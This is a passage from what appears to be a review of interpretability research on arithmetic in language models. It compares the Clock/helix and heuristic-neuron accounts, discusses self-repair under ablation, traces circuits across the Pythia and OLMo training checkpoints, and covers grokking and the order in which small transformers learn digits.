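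The two kinds of combination are harder to separate in Haiku. The lookup-table features for 6 and 9 feed the features for sums ending in 95, where the paths meet. But Haiku could still narrow the answer to about five numbers without them. Size information must therefore also reach the output another way, probably through features that add directly to the logits of numbers near 92.

### Many rules or one algorithm

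Researchers disagree about how models produce these partial answers. A model may use many separate rules that happen to support the same number, or one algorithm whose parts look like separate rules when researchers study one neuron at a time.

Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use separate rules. They credit Zhou and colleagues with finding Fourier features that matter for addition, but call this "only a partial view". Zhou and colleagues studied one operation in a model they had fine-tuned for it, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations in models without such training. They found additional kinds of neurons, some of which, such as those for identical operands, are hard to describe as positions on a circle. They accept that some of the rules may rely on Fourier features.

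Kantamneni and Tegmark published their Clock account a few months later and found the circles in models without fine-tuning. They argue for a single algorithm because the helix replaced the real activity well and because some layers build the helix for the sum before later layers read it. They suggest that models learn the helix because circles tolerate noise better than a straight line does, and point out that the decimal digits people use are also a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

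They also list reasons for doubt. The helix fits less well in Llama-3.1-8B, and some of the Llama-3-8B neurons that Nikankin and colleagues published have patterns unlike any they saw in GPT-J. Even small one-layer transformers can learn a different method for modular addition, known as "Pizza". So the Clock might be one of several methods that a model uses together.

Ameisen and colleagues take a position in between. They write that Haiku's features show essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and that some resemble the GPT-J neurons. But some important features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. Fourier terms don't describe these features, because over a wide range the numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999) don't recur at a fixed interval. They think such features may account for some of the error in the helix's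 fit. They also caution that some of the less important, roughly periodic features could be artifacts of how the transcoder divides up the activity.

Part of the dispute is about words, because a neuron that reads a circle can look exactly like a rule. Suppose its input is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(x-5)}{10}$$

where x is the sum. The input is 1 for sums ending in 5, about 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower for the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron fires only when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of the Clock.

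Ranges are a better test. A neuron that read only the circle of period 100 and fired for answers from 150 to 180 would also fire for answers from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If it supported the answers in all three bands equally, exactly a third of the subtractions in those bands (with operands up to 300) would have answers from 150 to 180. Nikankin and colleagues required a 60% overlap for the label, so a neuron that meets that threshold must use something besides that circle. It could use the straight line in the helix, so this is evidence against a model made only of circles but not against the helix as a whole.

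Three experiments could do more to separate the two accounts:

- **Turn one circle.** If the circle of period 10 represents the last digit for the whole model, turning the activity on it by 36 degrees should raise the last digit by one in every sum. If the model relies on unrelated rules, many of them should ignore the change. The steering in *Arithmetic in the Wild* comes close to this, but it needed greatly enlarged circles.
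- **Rebuild the neurons from the helix.** Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted waves preserved most of GPT-J's performance, but they fitted each neuron separately, with a line and four waves for each of a, b and a+b, which leaves a lot of freedom. A stricter version would compute all the inputs from one shared helix, and would include the heuristic neurons in Llama-3-8B.
- **Remove only what doesn't fit.** Someone could ablate Haiku's features for numbers that start with 9, or Llama's neurons for identical operands, and measure how many answers change. A large loss would show that the rules outside the Clock do a substantial share of the work.

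For addition, the evidence doesn't fit an unordered bag of rules very well. Haiku's features feed one another in a consistent order, and the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B fall into clusters, one for each period. But nobody has shown that the helix accounts for everything, and the evidence for many separate rules is stronger for multiplication and division. The mechanism may also differ between models. Fu and colleagues found that small models trained on single-token addition can learn different representations depending on the optimizer, the procedure that updates their parameters.

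### Why ablation can misstate a pathway's weight

Ablation shows what a model loses without a pathway, but that loss may not match the pathway's weight in the intact model, because other components can respond to the change. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues saw some heads take over from others in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues later described a similar effect for whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. They warn that ranking components by their effect under ablation doesn't fully reflect how the intact network works.

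In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair after ablating single attention heads. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3, which is the amount the rest of the model has made up. Measuring the head's contribution by ablation would give 0.2, less than half of its direct effect.

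"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" describes an experiment on Pythia-1B that replaced each attention head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens of ordinary text. In this and other models, the paper found self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing head, for many heads in the later layers. The repair was seldom complete, and it varied so much from one token to the next that no constant factor could correct for it. Sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping.

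Self-repair can happen even when no later component responds. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the remaining 9.5 grow by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might explain about 30% of the self-repair they saw.

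The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head of Pythia-160M followed only by the rescaling, setting the output to zero could raise the correct logit even when the head had been contributing to it. Studies of arithmetic use several types of ablation. Nikankin and colleagues replaced activations with zeros to test single heuristics but with averages to test the circuit, so the two sets of losses aren't directly comparable.

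In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain self-repair differently. They asked four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether factual statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the answer's lead. Other components opposed the answer even in the intact model. As the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, these components opposed the answer less, and with a strong enough intervention they supported it. In Gemma-2-9B, one such component's contribution went from -2.1 to +3.9.

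Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Within the natural range of the signal, the counterweights' response was roughly proportional to the size of the intervention, with no sign of a backup that switches on at a particular strength. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three intervention strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This may be because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

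The right weight for a pathway depends on whether self-repair comes from backups or counterweights. Suppose a last-digit pathway adds 4 to 95's lead, but ablating it lowers the lead by only 3. If a backup added 1 only after the ablation, the pathway contributes 4 in the intact model. If the active pathway was causing a counterweight to subtract 1 all along, the pathway's net contribution is 3. Ablation alone can't distinguish these cases because it lowers the lead by 3 in both.

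None of these three studies tested arithmetic, so the size of the problem for sums is unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark found one suggestive result in GPT-J, where ablating some neurons raised the average logit of the correct sum but didn't improve accuracy. They suspect that the ablation helped a few prompts a lot and left others unchanged, but didn't investigate further.

Even without self-repair, shares of accuracy need not add up to 100%, and the toy model is an extreme case. With both pathways, it always answers 36+59 correctly. Without the last-digit pathway, it answers 92, so accuracy falls by 100 points. Without the size pathway, it guesses among the 20 numbers ending in 5, so accuracy falls by 95 points. The two losses add up to 195 points.

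The opposite happens when two components can partly replace each other, as attention and the MLPs can for the last digit in GPT-2-XL. Removing both reduces performance by more than the two separate losses combined. Ahmad and colleagues found a related effect in models with two main neurons, where a weak intervention on both moved the counterweights by more than the sum of the separate effects. Ameisen and colleagues caution that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary, especially when several work in parallel.

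One remedy is to average what a pathway adds when the other is present and what it adds when the other is absent. In the toy model, the last-digit pathway adds 100 points of accuracy when the size pathway is present and 4.5 when it is absent, for an average of about 52. The size pathway averages about 47. These averages do add up to the total gain over guessing, but the number of ablations needed grows quickly with the number of pathways.

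Self-repair can also distort comparisons between checkpoints, because the amount of it can change as a model trains. A pathway might add 2 to the correct answer's lead at both an early and a late checkpoint. If nothing compensates for its removal early on, but other components make up 1 later, ablation will show its contribution falling from 2 to 1. Measuring the pathway's direct effect on the logits at both checkpoints would reveal the discrepancy, but would miss any effect that passes through later components.

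## Arithmetic mechanisms across the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo

Most of the experiments so far used fully trained models, so they can't show how a model's relative reliance on its last-digit and size pathways develops. Showing that requires checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, are families of open models with such checkpoints.

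### What would count as a gradual shift

Let $c_k(t)$ be the amount that pathway k adds to the correct answer's lead over a wrong answer at checkpoint t. The pathway's weight at that checkpoint is

$$w_k(t) = \frac{c_k(t)}{\sum_j c_j(t)}$$

In a gradual shift, these weights move steadily over many checkpoints. Two other changes can look similar. All the pathways may grow in proportion, which makes the model more accurate without changing any of these weights. Or one pathway may replace another, so that the old pathway's contribution falls to zero. The example below uses invented contributions for an early, a middle and a late checkpoint.

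| Pattern | Last-digit pathway adds | Size pathway adds | Weight of the last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing together | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Gradual shift | 1, 4, 9 | 3, 4, 6 | 25%, 50%, 60% |
| Replacement | 0, 2, 4 | 4, 2, 0 | 0%, 50%, 100% |

In the gradual shift, the size pathway's contribution doubles while its weight falls from 75% to 40%. Both pathways are present throughout, so checking only whether each one exists would not distinguish this pattern from the one in which they grow together.

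Researchers have to use the same sums and wrong answers at every checkpoint. If they test each checkpoint only on sums that it gets right, the set of sums changes as the model improves, and that alone can change the weights. Averages can also hide sudden changes. If a hundred sums each switch abruptly from one pathway to the other at different times, the average weight changes smoothly. Researchers therefore also need the weights for individual sums, at checkpoints close enough together to catch a switch.

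Checking the model's errors would take less work. If the last-digit pathway gains weight during training, near misses should become rarer relative to errors of exactly 10, as in the toy model of 36+59. But the same change could occur if that pathway became more accurate without gaining weight, so the errors alone couldn't show which had happened.

### The heuristic neurons of Pythia-6.9B

Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know whether the heuristic neurons they had found in fully trained models replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined Pythia-6.9B at 13 checkpoints, every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so by the first checkpoint the model had already been trained on about 48 billion of its 300 billion tokens.

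They first looked for the final heuristic neurons in earlier checkpoints. A neuron counted as present if it already had its final label, such as "answers between 150 and 180". The share of final neurons already present, averaged over all rules and the four operators, rose gradually during training. However, a neuron gets a label only when its score reaches 0.6, so one whose score rises from 0.59 to 0.61 counts as new even though it has hardly changed.

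Earlier checkpoints might also have relied on heuristics that later disappeared. To test this, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those that also appear in the final model. On average, the neurons shared with the final model accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance.

This average may hide a trend. Almost all the heuristic neurons in the last few checkpoints should be lasting ones, because the model has little training left in which to lose them. If the share is close to 100% in those checkpoints, it must be below the 79% average at some earlier ones.

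The researchers repeated their ablation experiment at each checkpoint, on 50 correctly answered problems per operator. They removed 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem. Removing 25 brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the heuristics emerged steadily and did not replace another mechanism. They suggest that models learn simple strategies early and then reinforce them, perhaps too much. They consider it unclear whether regularization (training methods that discourage overfitting) would help.

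### Whether another mechanism came first

EleutherAI published 33 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from before step 23,000. The researchers started at that step because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, but this excludes the period in which a different mechanism is most likely to have existed. A model that could estimate the size of a sum but not its last digit might answer 92 to 36+59, instead of 95. It would get almost every sum wrong, so judged by accuracy alone, it would seem to have no mechanism for addition. This is a realistic possibility, since the GPT-2-XL network that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch seemed to learn size better than last digits.

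The ablation experiment shows that no other mechanism could produce the answers on its own from step 23,000 onwards, but it can't exclude one that worked together with the heuristics. As in the toy model, removing one part can eliminate nearly all of the accuracy even if other parts contribute substantially to it. The result is also weak evidence against an algorithm because, as in Llama-3-8B, many of the removed neurons directly raise the correct answer's logit.

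Checkpoints are also hard to compare when accuracy falls to nearly zero at all of them. The smaller ablations of 5 and 10 neurons leave more room for differences, but they still measure accuracy instead of shares of the logit. Each checkpoint was also tested only on problems it had answered correctly. Even the finished Pythia-6.9B gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong, so the correctly answered problems are a small sample that changes between checkpoints.

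The overlap with the final neurons is a poor measure of pathway weight. A neuron can keep its label while its effect on the answer triples. If the rule "ends in 8" moves from one neuron to another, the overlap falls, although the last-digit pathway may contribute as much as before.

Averaging over the rules hides the order in which the model learned them, which is the most important information here. Suppose that at step 23,000 the model had 80% of its final range neurons but only 20% of its final last-digit neurons. If the two groups were equally large, the overlap would be 50%, the same as if half of each group were present. Only the 80/20 split would suggest that the model learned size before last digits. The labelling procedure already assigns each neuron its rules at each checkpoint, so plotting a separate curve for each type of rule should require little new work.

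The researchers' conclusion is broader than their results support. The results show that Pythia-6.9B depended on heuristic neurons from step 23,000 onwards and gradually acquired the ones it had at the end of training, but not whether the weights of its pathways changed during that time.

Later studies fill only part of this gap. Fu and colleagues tracked particular remainders through pretraining, but only in the embeddings, and they had no matching measure for size. Todd and colleagues found that fine-tuning sharpens a model's existing circles for sums, but they started from a model that had finished pretraining.

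### Greater-than in smaller Pythia models

Comparison has a longer record than addition because small models can compare numbers. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits through the training of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. One of their four tasks was to complete Hanna and colleagues' earlier sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17-something, and they used the same score for valid years.

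Greater-than behaviour appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens of training, and every model with at least 160 million parameters learned it at roughly the same rate. Pythia-6.9B had trained on more than 20 times as much text by the checkpoint where Nikankin and colleagues first found good arithmetic. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a rough preference for later years scores well on greater-than, while a rough estimate of a sum gets no credit.

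Tigges and colleagues used a refined form of attribution patching to find the circuit at each checkpoint, keeping the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. They then looked in each circuit for known types of attention head. Induction heads continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and successor heads make the next item in a sequence more likely, such as 12 after 11 or Friday after Thursday. Both types support the greater-than task in the Pythia models, and both emerged at about the same time as the ability to do it.

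The heads that perform these functions can change during training. In Pythia-160m, the main successor head, in layer 5, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training. At the same time, a head in layer 11 became more of a successor head, and the model's performance on greater-than stayed stable. A measure of overlap between individual neurons or heads would show a loss here, even if the second head took over the first one's function.

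It is less certain whether the head did take over. Its successor score is calculated from its parameters and measures how often it would favour the correct next item if it attended to a given number, weekday or month. The score doesn't measure how much the head contributes to choosing a year. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable, but leave the mechanism to future work.

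They also didn't characterise the MLPs, which make the comparison in GPT-2 small. The evidence therefore shows that the greater-than skill persists while some of its heads change, but not that the method of comparing years stays the same.

The researchers tested whether a model's method stays stable on only one task, in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task has three steps, each carried out by known types of attention head. For each step, the researchers divided the effect of those heads by that of all the heads that could influence the step. These ratios changed little after the circuit had formed and were generally above 50%, even though individual heads joined and left the circuit. One head in Pythia-160m began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion.

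These ratios are close to the pathway weights that a study of addition would need. The researchers calculated them at every checkpoint of Pythia-160m after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints for larger models. The same approach could compare last-digit neurons with size neurons, but it would have to account for the sign of each effect. The ratios for at least the first two steps ignore sign, so a head that lowers the correct answer's lead counts as much as one that raises it.

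Across all four tasks, larger models generally had more stable circuits, and circuits became more similar to the final one as training went on. Exceptions included large changes late in training to the circuit for choosing "he" or "she". Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, might behave differently, and addition is plausibly one of these tasks.

### How much a circuit reveals about one task

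All of these studies assume that the parts a method selects for a task belong to that task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this assumption in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including two-digit addition, in five finished models with up to 4 billion parameters. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, made up of the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

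A method that gives a useful description of addition should find many of the same units for different sums. The researchers therefore identified the units that appeared in at least half of a task's individual circuits and calculated what fraction of each circuit these units made up. This fraction, which they call reuse, had a median of 88.6% for heads and MLPs but only 3.9% for neurons.

The circuit should also matter more for its own task than for others. Here the earlier result was reversed, and neurons were more task-specific than heads and MLPs. Switching off a task's own heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's, compared with 29.4 points for neurons.

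Addition was a partial exception. Removing only the heads and MLPs that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks. Even so, circuits made of whole MLPs are too coarse to separate the pathways within addition. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for individual sums contained essentially all 28 of the model's MLPs. A last-digit pathway and a size pathway would both run through these MLPs, so the balance between the two could change without changing the circuit.

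The low reuse of neurons is less of a problem for arithmetic than it sounds, because different sums should use different neurons if each sum activates the rules that fit it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for each sum contained about 22,900 neurons, or 10% of the model's MLP neurons, but only about 900 appeared in at least half of the circuits. Some of that variation must be noise, though, because Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that a model needs far fewer than 10% of its neurons for a sum.

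The choice of attribution method also matters. Li and Subramani used two methods, and the circuits of heads and MLPs that the two found for the same task had an average overlap of just 0.23 (shared units divided by units in either circuit). With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani used that method to study checkpoints, and Tigges and colleagues had also used it.

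### Ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani then followed the heads and MLPs of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through a training run of roughly 4 trillion tokens. Eight of their ten checkpoints came from the main stage of pretraining. The other two came from the ends of separate anneals, short final stages in which the model trained on about 51 billion tokens of selected text while the learning rate fell.

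This analysis used a stricter definition of reuse, counting only the units that appeared in at least 95% of a task's individual circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67% across the six tasks. It then declined, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, and was between 7 and 19% on addition for the rest of the main stage. Each circuit contains about 27 of the model's 272 heads and MLPs, so 7 to 19% means that about two to five units were common to nearly all the sums.

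Reuse compares the circuits for different sums at the same checkpoint, so the decline means that these circuits came to have less in common. It doesn't mean that the model discarded its early addition components. The model may have developed separate rules for different kinds of sum. A simpler possibility is that early in training, when it couldn't add, it processed every prompt in much the same way.

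The model's accuracy gives little reason to prefer the first explanation, because it stayed near chance on addition for most of the main stage. This also makes it hard to tell whether the circuit mattered. The researchers measured its necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random units} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

where the random units match the circuit in number and type. Just before the anneals, the intact model got 2% of additions right. On a test of 200 questions, the number used for the other models, that would be four correct answers, and a single answer more or less would change the necessity by 25 percentage points.

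Necessity changed most clearly in the task about John and Mary. Its circuit, here the top 30% of units, had a necessity of 50 to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 9 to 13% after the anneals. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found stability for the same task in Pythia, which didn't have a final stage on selected text. The fall may mean that other components had taken over, or that removing random units did more damage than before, since necessity depends on the difference between that damage and the damage from removing the circuit.

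Addition accuracy also changed most in the anneals, rising from 2% to 37% over a little more than 1% of the run's training text. This was probably because the selected text contained more material like the test questions. For this model, studying how the last-digit and size pathways develop would require closely spaced checkpoints from within the anneals, because at most main-stage checkpoints the model can't yet add.

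## Small transformers trained on arithmetic from the start

Researchers have barely studied the period in which Pythia and OLMo models start to add. They can inspect every training step of a small network trained only on arithmetic, and repeat the run from different random parameters. They also know which sums the network was trained on, so they can tell memorised answers from those produced by a general method.

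### Grokking on modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 60 and 80, the sum is 140, so the answer is 27. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

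The network soon got every training sum right but failed on most unseen ones. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

The finished network uses the Clock method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for GPT-J. It places each number n on five circles, at an angle of 2πkn/113 on the circle with frequency k. Nanda and colleagues also found the multiplication step, which has not been found in GPT-J. The cosines and sines of the angles for a+b explained 93 to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activity along ten directions. Most of the 512 neurons each worked with a single frequency, much like the clusters of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

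Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could go back through training and measure the general mechanism separately from memorisation. They used two versions of the loss, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. The restricted loss keeps only the waves in the logits that belong to the five circles, so it shows how well the general mechanism does alone. The excluded loss removes those waves and is measured on the training sums, so it shows how well the network does from memory.

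| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still gets the training sums right and the unseen ones wrong, but it relies less and less on memory for the training sums. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only in the cleanup phase, after the general mechanism has formed.

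The researchers attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The circles solve the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours them. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network didn't grok.

A steady change can produce a sudden jump. Suppose, for example, that memorisation supports the correct answer on a training sum but supports a wrong answer equally strongly on an unseen sum. Suppose also that the general mechanism supports the correct answer on both.

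| General mechanism adds | Memorisation adds | Weight of the general mechanism on the training sum | Training sum | Unseen sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 5 | 38% | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | 3 | 63% | Right | Right |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | Right | Right |

As the weight shifts steadily from memorisation to the general mechanism, the correct answer's lead on the training sum stays at 8. The network's answer to the unseen sum changes from wrong to right as soon as the general mechanism outweighs memorisation. If this happens for most unseen sums at about the same time, accuracy on them jumps even though nothing in the network has changed abruptly.

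This is good evidence that one mechanism can gradually replace another without the change showing in accuracy. But the two losses don't exactly measure how much each pathway contributes, and both depend on the five frequencies the finished network uses. If the network used circles at other frequencies for a while and then dropped them, their contribution would look like memorisation in the excluded loss.

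### Which circles survive

Networks drop most of their circles during training. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied modular addition in a simpler network without attention, which passes the embeddings of the two numbers through two layers of 100 neurons each. Random embeddings contain a faint version of every possible circle. Some of the experiments used a modulus of 59, which allows 29 circles. Only three to five circles usually survive training, and the rest shrink to almost nothing.

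Chance has a large influence on which circles survive training. The researchers trained networks from 10 random sets of embeddings, 50 times each, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a circle's initial strength and how often it survived. When they made one circle much stronger before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. Because they changed the strength themselves, this is convincing evidence that initial strength affects survival.

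They also used each circle's initial strength and its growth in the first few steps to predict whether it would survive, and were right 83.8% of the time. If three to five of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will disappear is right 83 to 90% of the time, so the result means little unless the researchers balanced the surviving and disappearing groups.

Although the circles compete, the network needs several of them to do the task well. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle in a trained network, the network couldn't do the task. The loss was still considerable with two circles and close to zero with three. As in decimal addition, each extra circle helps separate numbers that are close together on another circle.

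To describe how the circles affect one another during training, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} x_j + b_i$$

where x is the strength of a circle in the embeddings. If α is negative for a pair, circle i grows more slowly when circle j is strong, which suggests competition. If it is positive, the circles seem to help each other. The equation reproduced the training curves well even when most of the α values were zero, and it included pairs of both kinds. But it only describes how the strengths moved together. Strength in the embeddings also isn't the same as a contribution to the answer, as Fu and colleagues showed for the period-10 pattern in an LSTM.

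### A takeover by six or eight neurons

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a more abrupt change in a network trained to take a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or -1, and output the product of three of them without being told which three. This task isn't arithmetic in the usual sense. The network had one layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples.

At each point in training, the researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons that gave the same answers as the whole network. They removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first. The remaining set was large until the network grokked, when it became far smaller. Across five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so the researchers suspect that the final set resembles a lookup table with roughly one neuron per combination.

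The surviving neurons were no larger than the others until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly while the rest slowly shrank. After the jump, the other neurons on their own became worse at the task. Merrill and colleagues interpret this as competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises.

The two studies of grokking differ somewhat on how quickly the change happens. In the modular addition network, the general mechanism grew for 8,000 epochs before the jump, while in the product task the winning neurons were largely inactive until just before it. Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because Merrill and colleagues compared final answers, which can hide a slow shift. But the size of the neurons' weights, which can reveal gradual growth, also rose late and fast in their study.

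They also found that "memorisation" is too simple a name for the early phase. In a side experiment, a two-layer transformer learning addition answered some unseen sums correctly long before it grokked. Its accuracy on unseen sums matched the share of them that appeared in the training data in the opposite order, such as 59+36 when it had trained on 36+59. It had apparently learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add. A network learning division, where order does matter, answered almost no unseen problems correctly before grokking.

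### Adding digits first, carrying later

Unlike modular addition, ordinary addition has tens, units and carries. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary five-digit addition, using 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums. The network reads and writes single digits, starting from the left. They divided the task of adding into three main parts.

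| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base Add | Adds the digits in one column and ignores carries | The units of 36+59 give 5 |
| Use Carry 1 | Adds a carry from the column to the right | The tens of 36+59 become 9 instead of 8 |
| Use Sum 9 | Passes a carry through a column that adds up to 9 | The tens of 45+55 |

Each digit of the answer had its own learning curve. The network learned the first digit, which is always 0 or 1, much faster than the others. For the middle digits, the loss started equally high for sums with and without a carry. It then fell quickly for both, but faster for the sums that needed only Base Add, with no carry.

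Ablation confirmed that the network divides some of this work among its three attention heads. Fixing one head's output at its average raised the loss on Base Add questions from 0.05 to 3.7, above the 2.3 that guessing among ten digits gives. Ablating either of the other two raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez think the MLP then combines the heads' results through a table of 60 memorised cases, but they didn't test this.

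The network never fully learned Use Sum 9, the step that passes a carry through a column whose digits add up to 9. It could do 45+55, but it failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 445+555. In random sums, a column adds up to 9 and receives a carry only about 5% of the time, so learning this step would have improved the network's accuracy very little. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that small transformers can learn it when the training data contains more of these cases. Of 46 models, 29 got over 99.99% of their problems right, with numbers of up to 13 digits. Those models all used the same basic circuit, although the heads that carried out its steps differed from model to model.

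The delay between adding digits and carrying suggests that the network learns these two skills at different times. It doesn't show how the weights behind them change during training, because the researchers ablated heads only in the finished network.

### Leading digits before last digits

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) is the small-model study most relevant to the balance between rough size and last digit. It trained a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers, each from 0 to 999, and tracked the error rate of every digit in the answer.

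The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. It needed about 25,000 steps for the tens and 40,000 for the units. It learned the digits in the same order when adding two numbers, and also when it had to write the answer backwards, with the units first.

The answers also became closer to the correct number long before they were exact. When the answer was written backwards, errors ranged over several hundred in the first 2,000 steps, but over only about 20 in either direction by step 60,000. They roughly followed a bell curve that narrowed during training. The GPT-2-XL network that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch made similar near misses.

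Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how much a single digit of the input reveals about a digit of the answer. They measure this with mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

which is zero when knowing X doesn't help to predict Y. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the sum is more likely to be above 2,000, so the leading digits are informative from the start. If one of them ends in 9, every last digit of the sum is still equally likely. To predict the last digit, the network has to combine all four units digits, and no single one gives it a partial reward.

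Knowing that a column produces a carry can narrow down that column's digit in the sum. If one of two numbers ends in 1 and the units column produces a carry, the other number must end in 9, so the sum ends in 0. The researchers therefore suggest that learning the higher digits teaches the network about carries, which then makes the lower digits easier to learn.

The researchers tested this by training the network without any feedback on the thousands digit. Its error rate on the other three digits stayed at about 90%, the rate expected from guessing, for all 800,000 steps. The network wrote its answers from the units digit up in this test, so it can't have been relying on a thousands digit it had already written. But learning a lower digit doesn't depend on learning every digit above it. The network still learned the units digit when the researchers replaced the tens digit with random numbers.

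Whether a network learns rough size first depends on the operation. When the same kind of network learned to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, it learned the product's digits from both ends at once, with the units digit among the first. The units digit of such a product depends on only two input digits, compared with four for the four-number sum.

These results make it plausible that a size pathway dominates early in training on addition and a last-digit pathway catches up later, but they don't establish it, because Zhao and colleagues measured only the network's outputs. As in grokking, a last-digit pathway could grow for a long time before it is strong enough to affect the error rate.

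### A skill that declines and recovers

In another experiment from the same study, the network compared two four-digit numbers and answered "greater than", "less than" or "equals". It trained on 45,000 examples, a fifth of them pairs of identical numbers. To test each digit separately, the researchers used pairs that differ in only one place, such as 9157 and 1157.

The network first improved on pairs that differ in the thousands digit, then got worse at them at about 200 steps, and later recovered. The same happened with two other random seeds. The researchers attribute the decline to the network learning when to answer "equals". Matching digits are evidence that two numbers are equal, and 9157 and 1157 match in three of their four digits.

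Given how the researchers generated the 45,000 training pairs, we would expect only about eight to match in the last three digits and differ in the first, compared with at least 9,000 identical pairs. A network that learned to answer "equals" whenever the last three digits matched would therefore hardly ever be wrong during training.

The error rate can't show whether the thousands-digit pathway's contribution shrank, or stayed the same while the contribution favouring "equals" grew larger than it.

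This kind of competition can persist after training. In a sorting task, the network sometimes mixed up parts of different numbers in its output. This happened in 6.6% of cases when two digits gave conflicting evidence about the order, as in 6589 and 6682, where the first number has the larger units digit but the second has the larger hundreds digit. The rate was 3.6% when the digits agreed, as in 6582 and 6689.

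### Procedures and remembered sums

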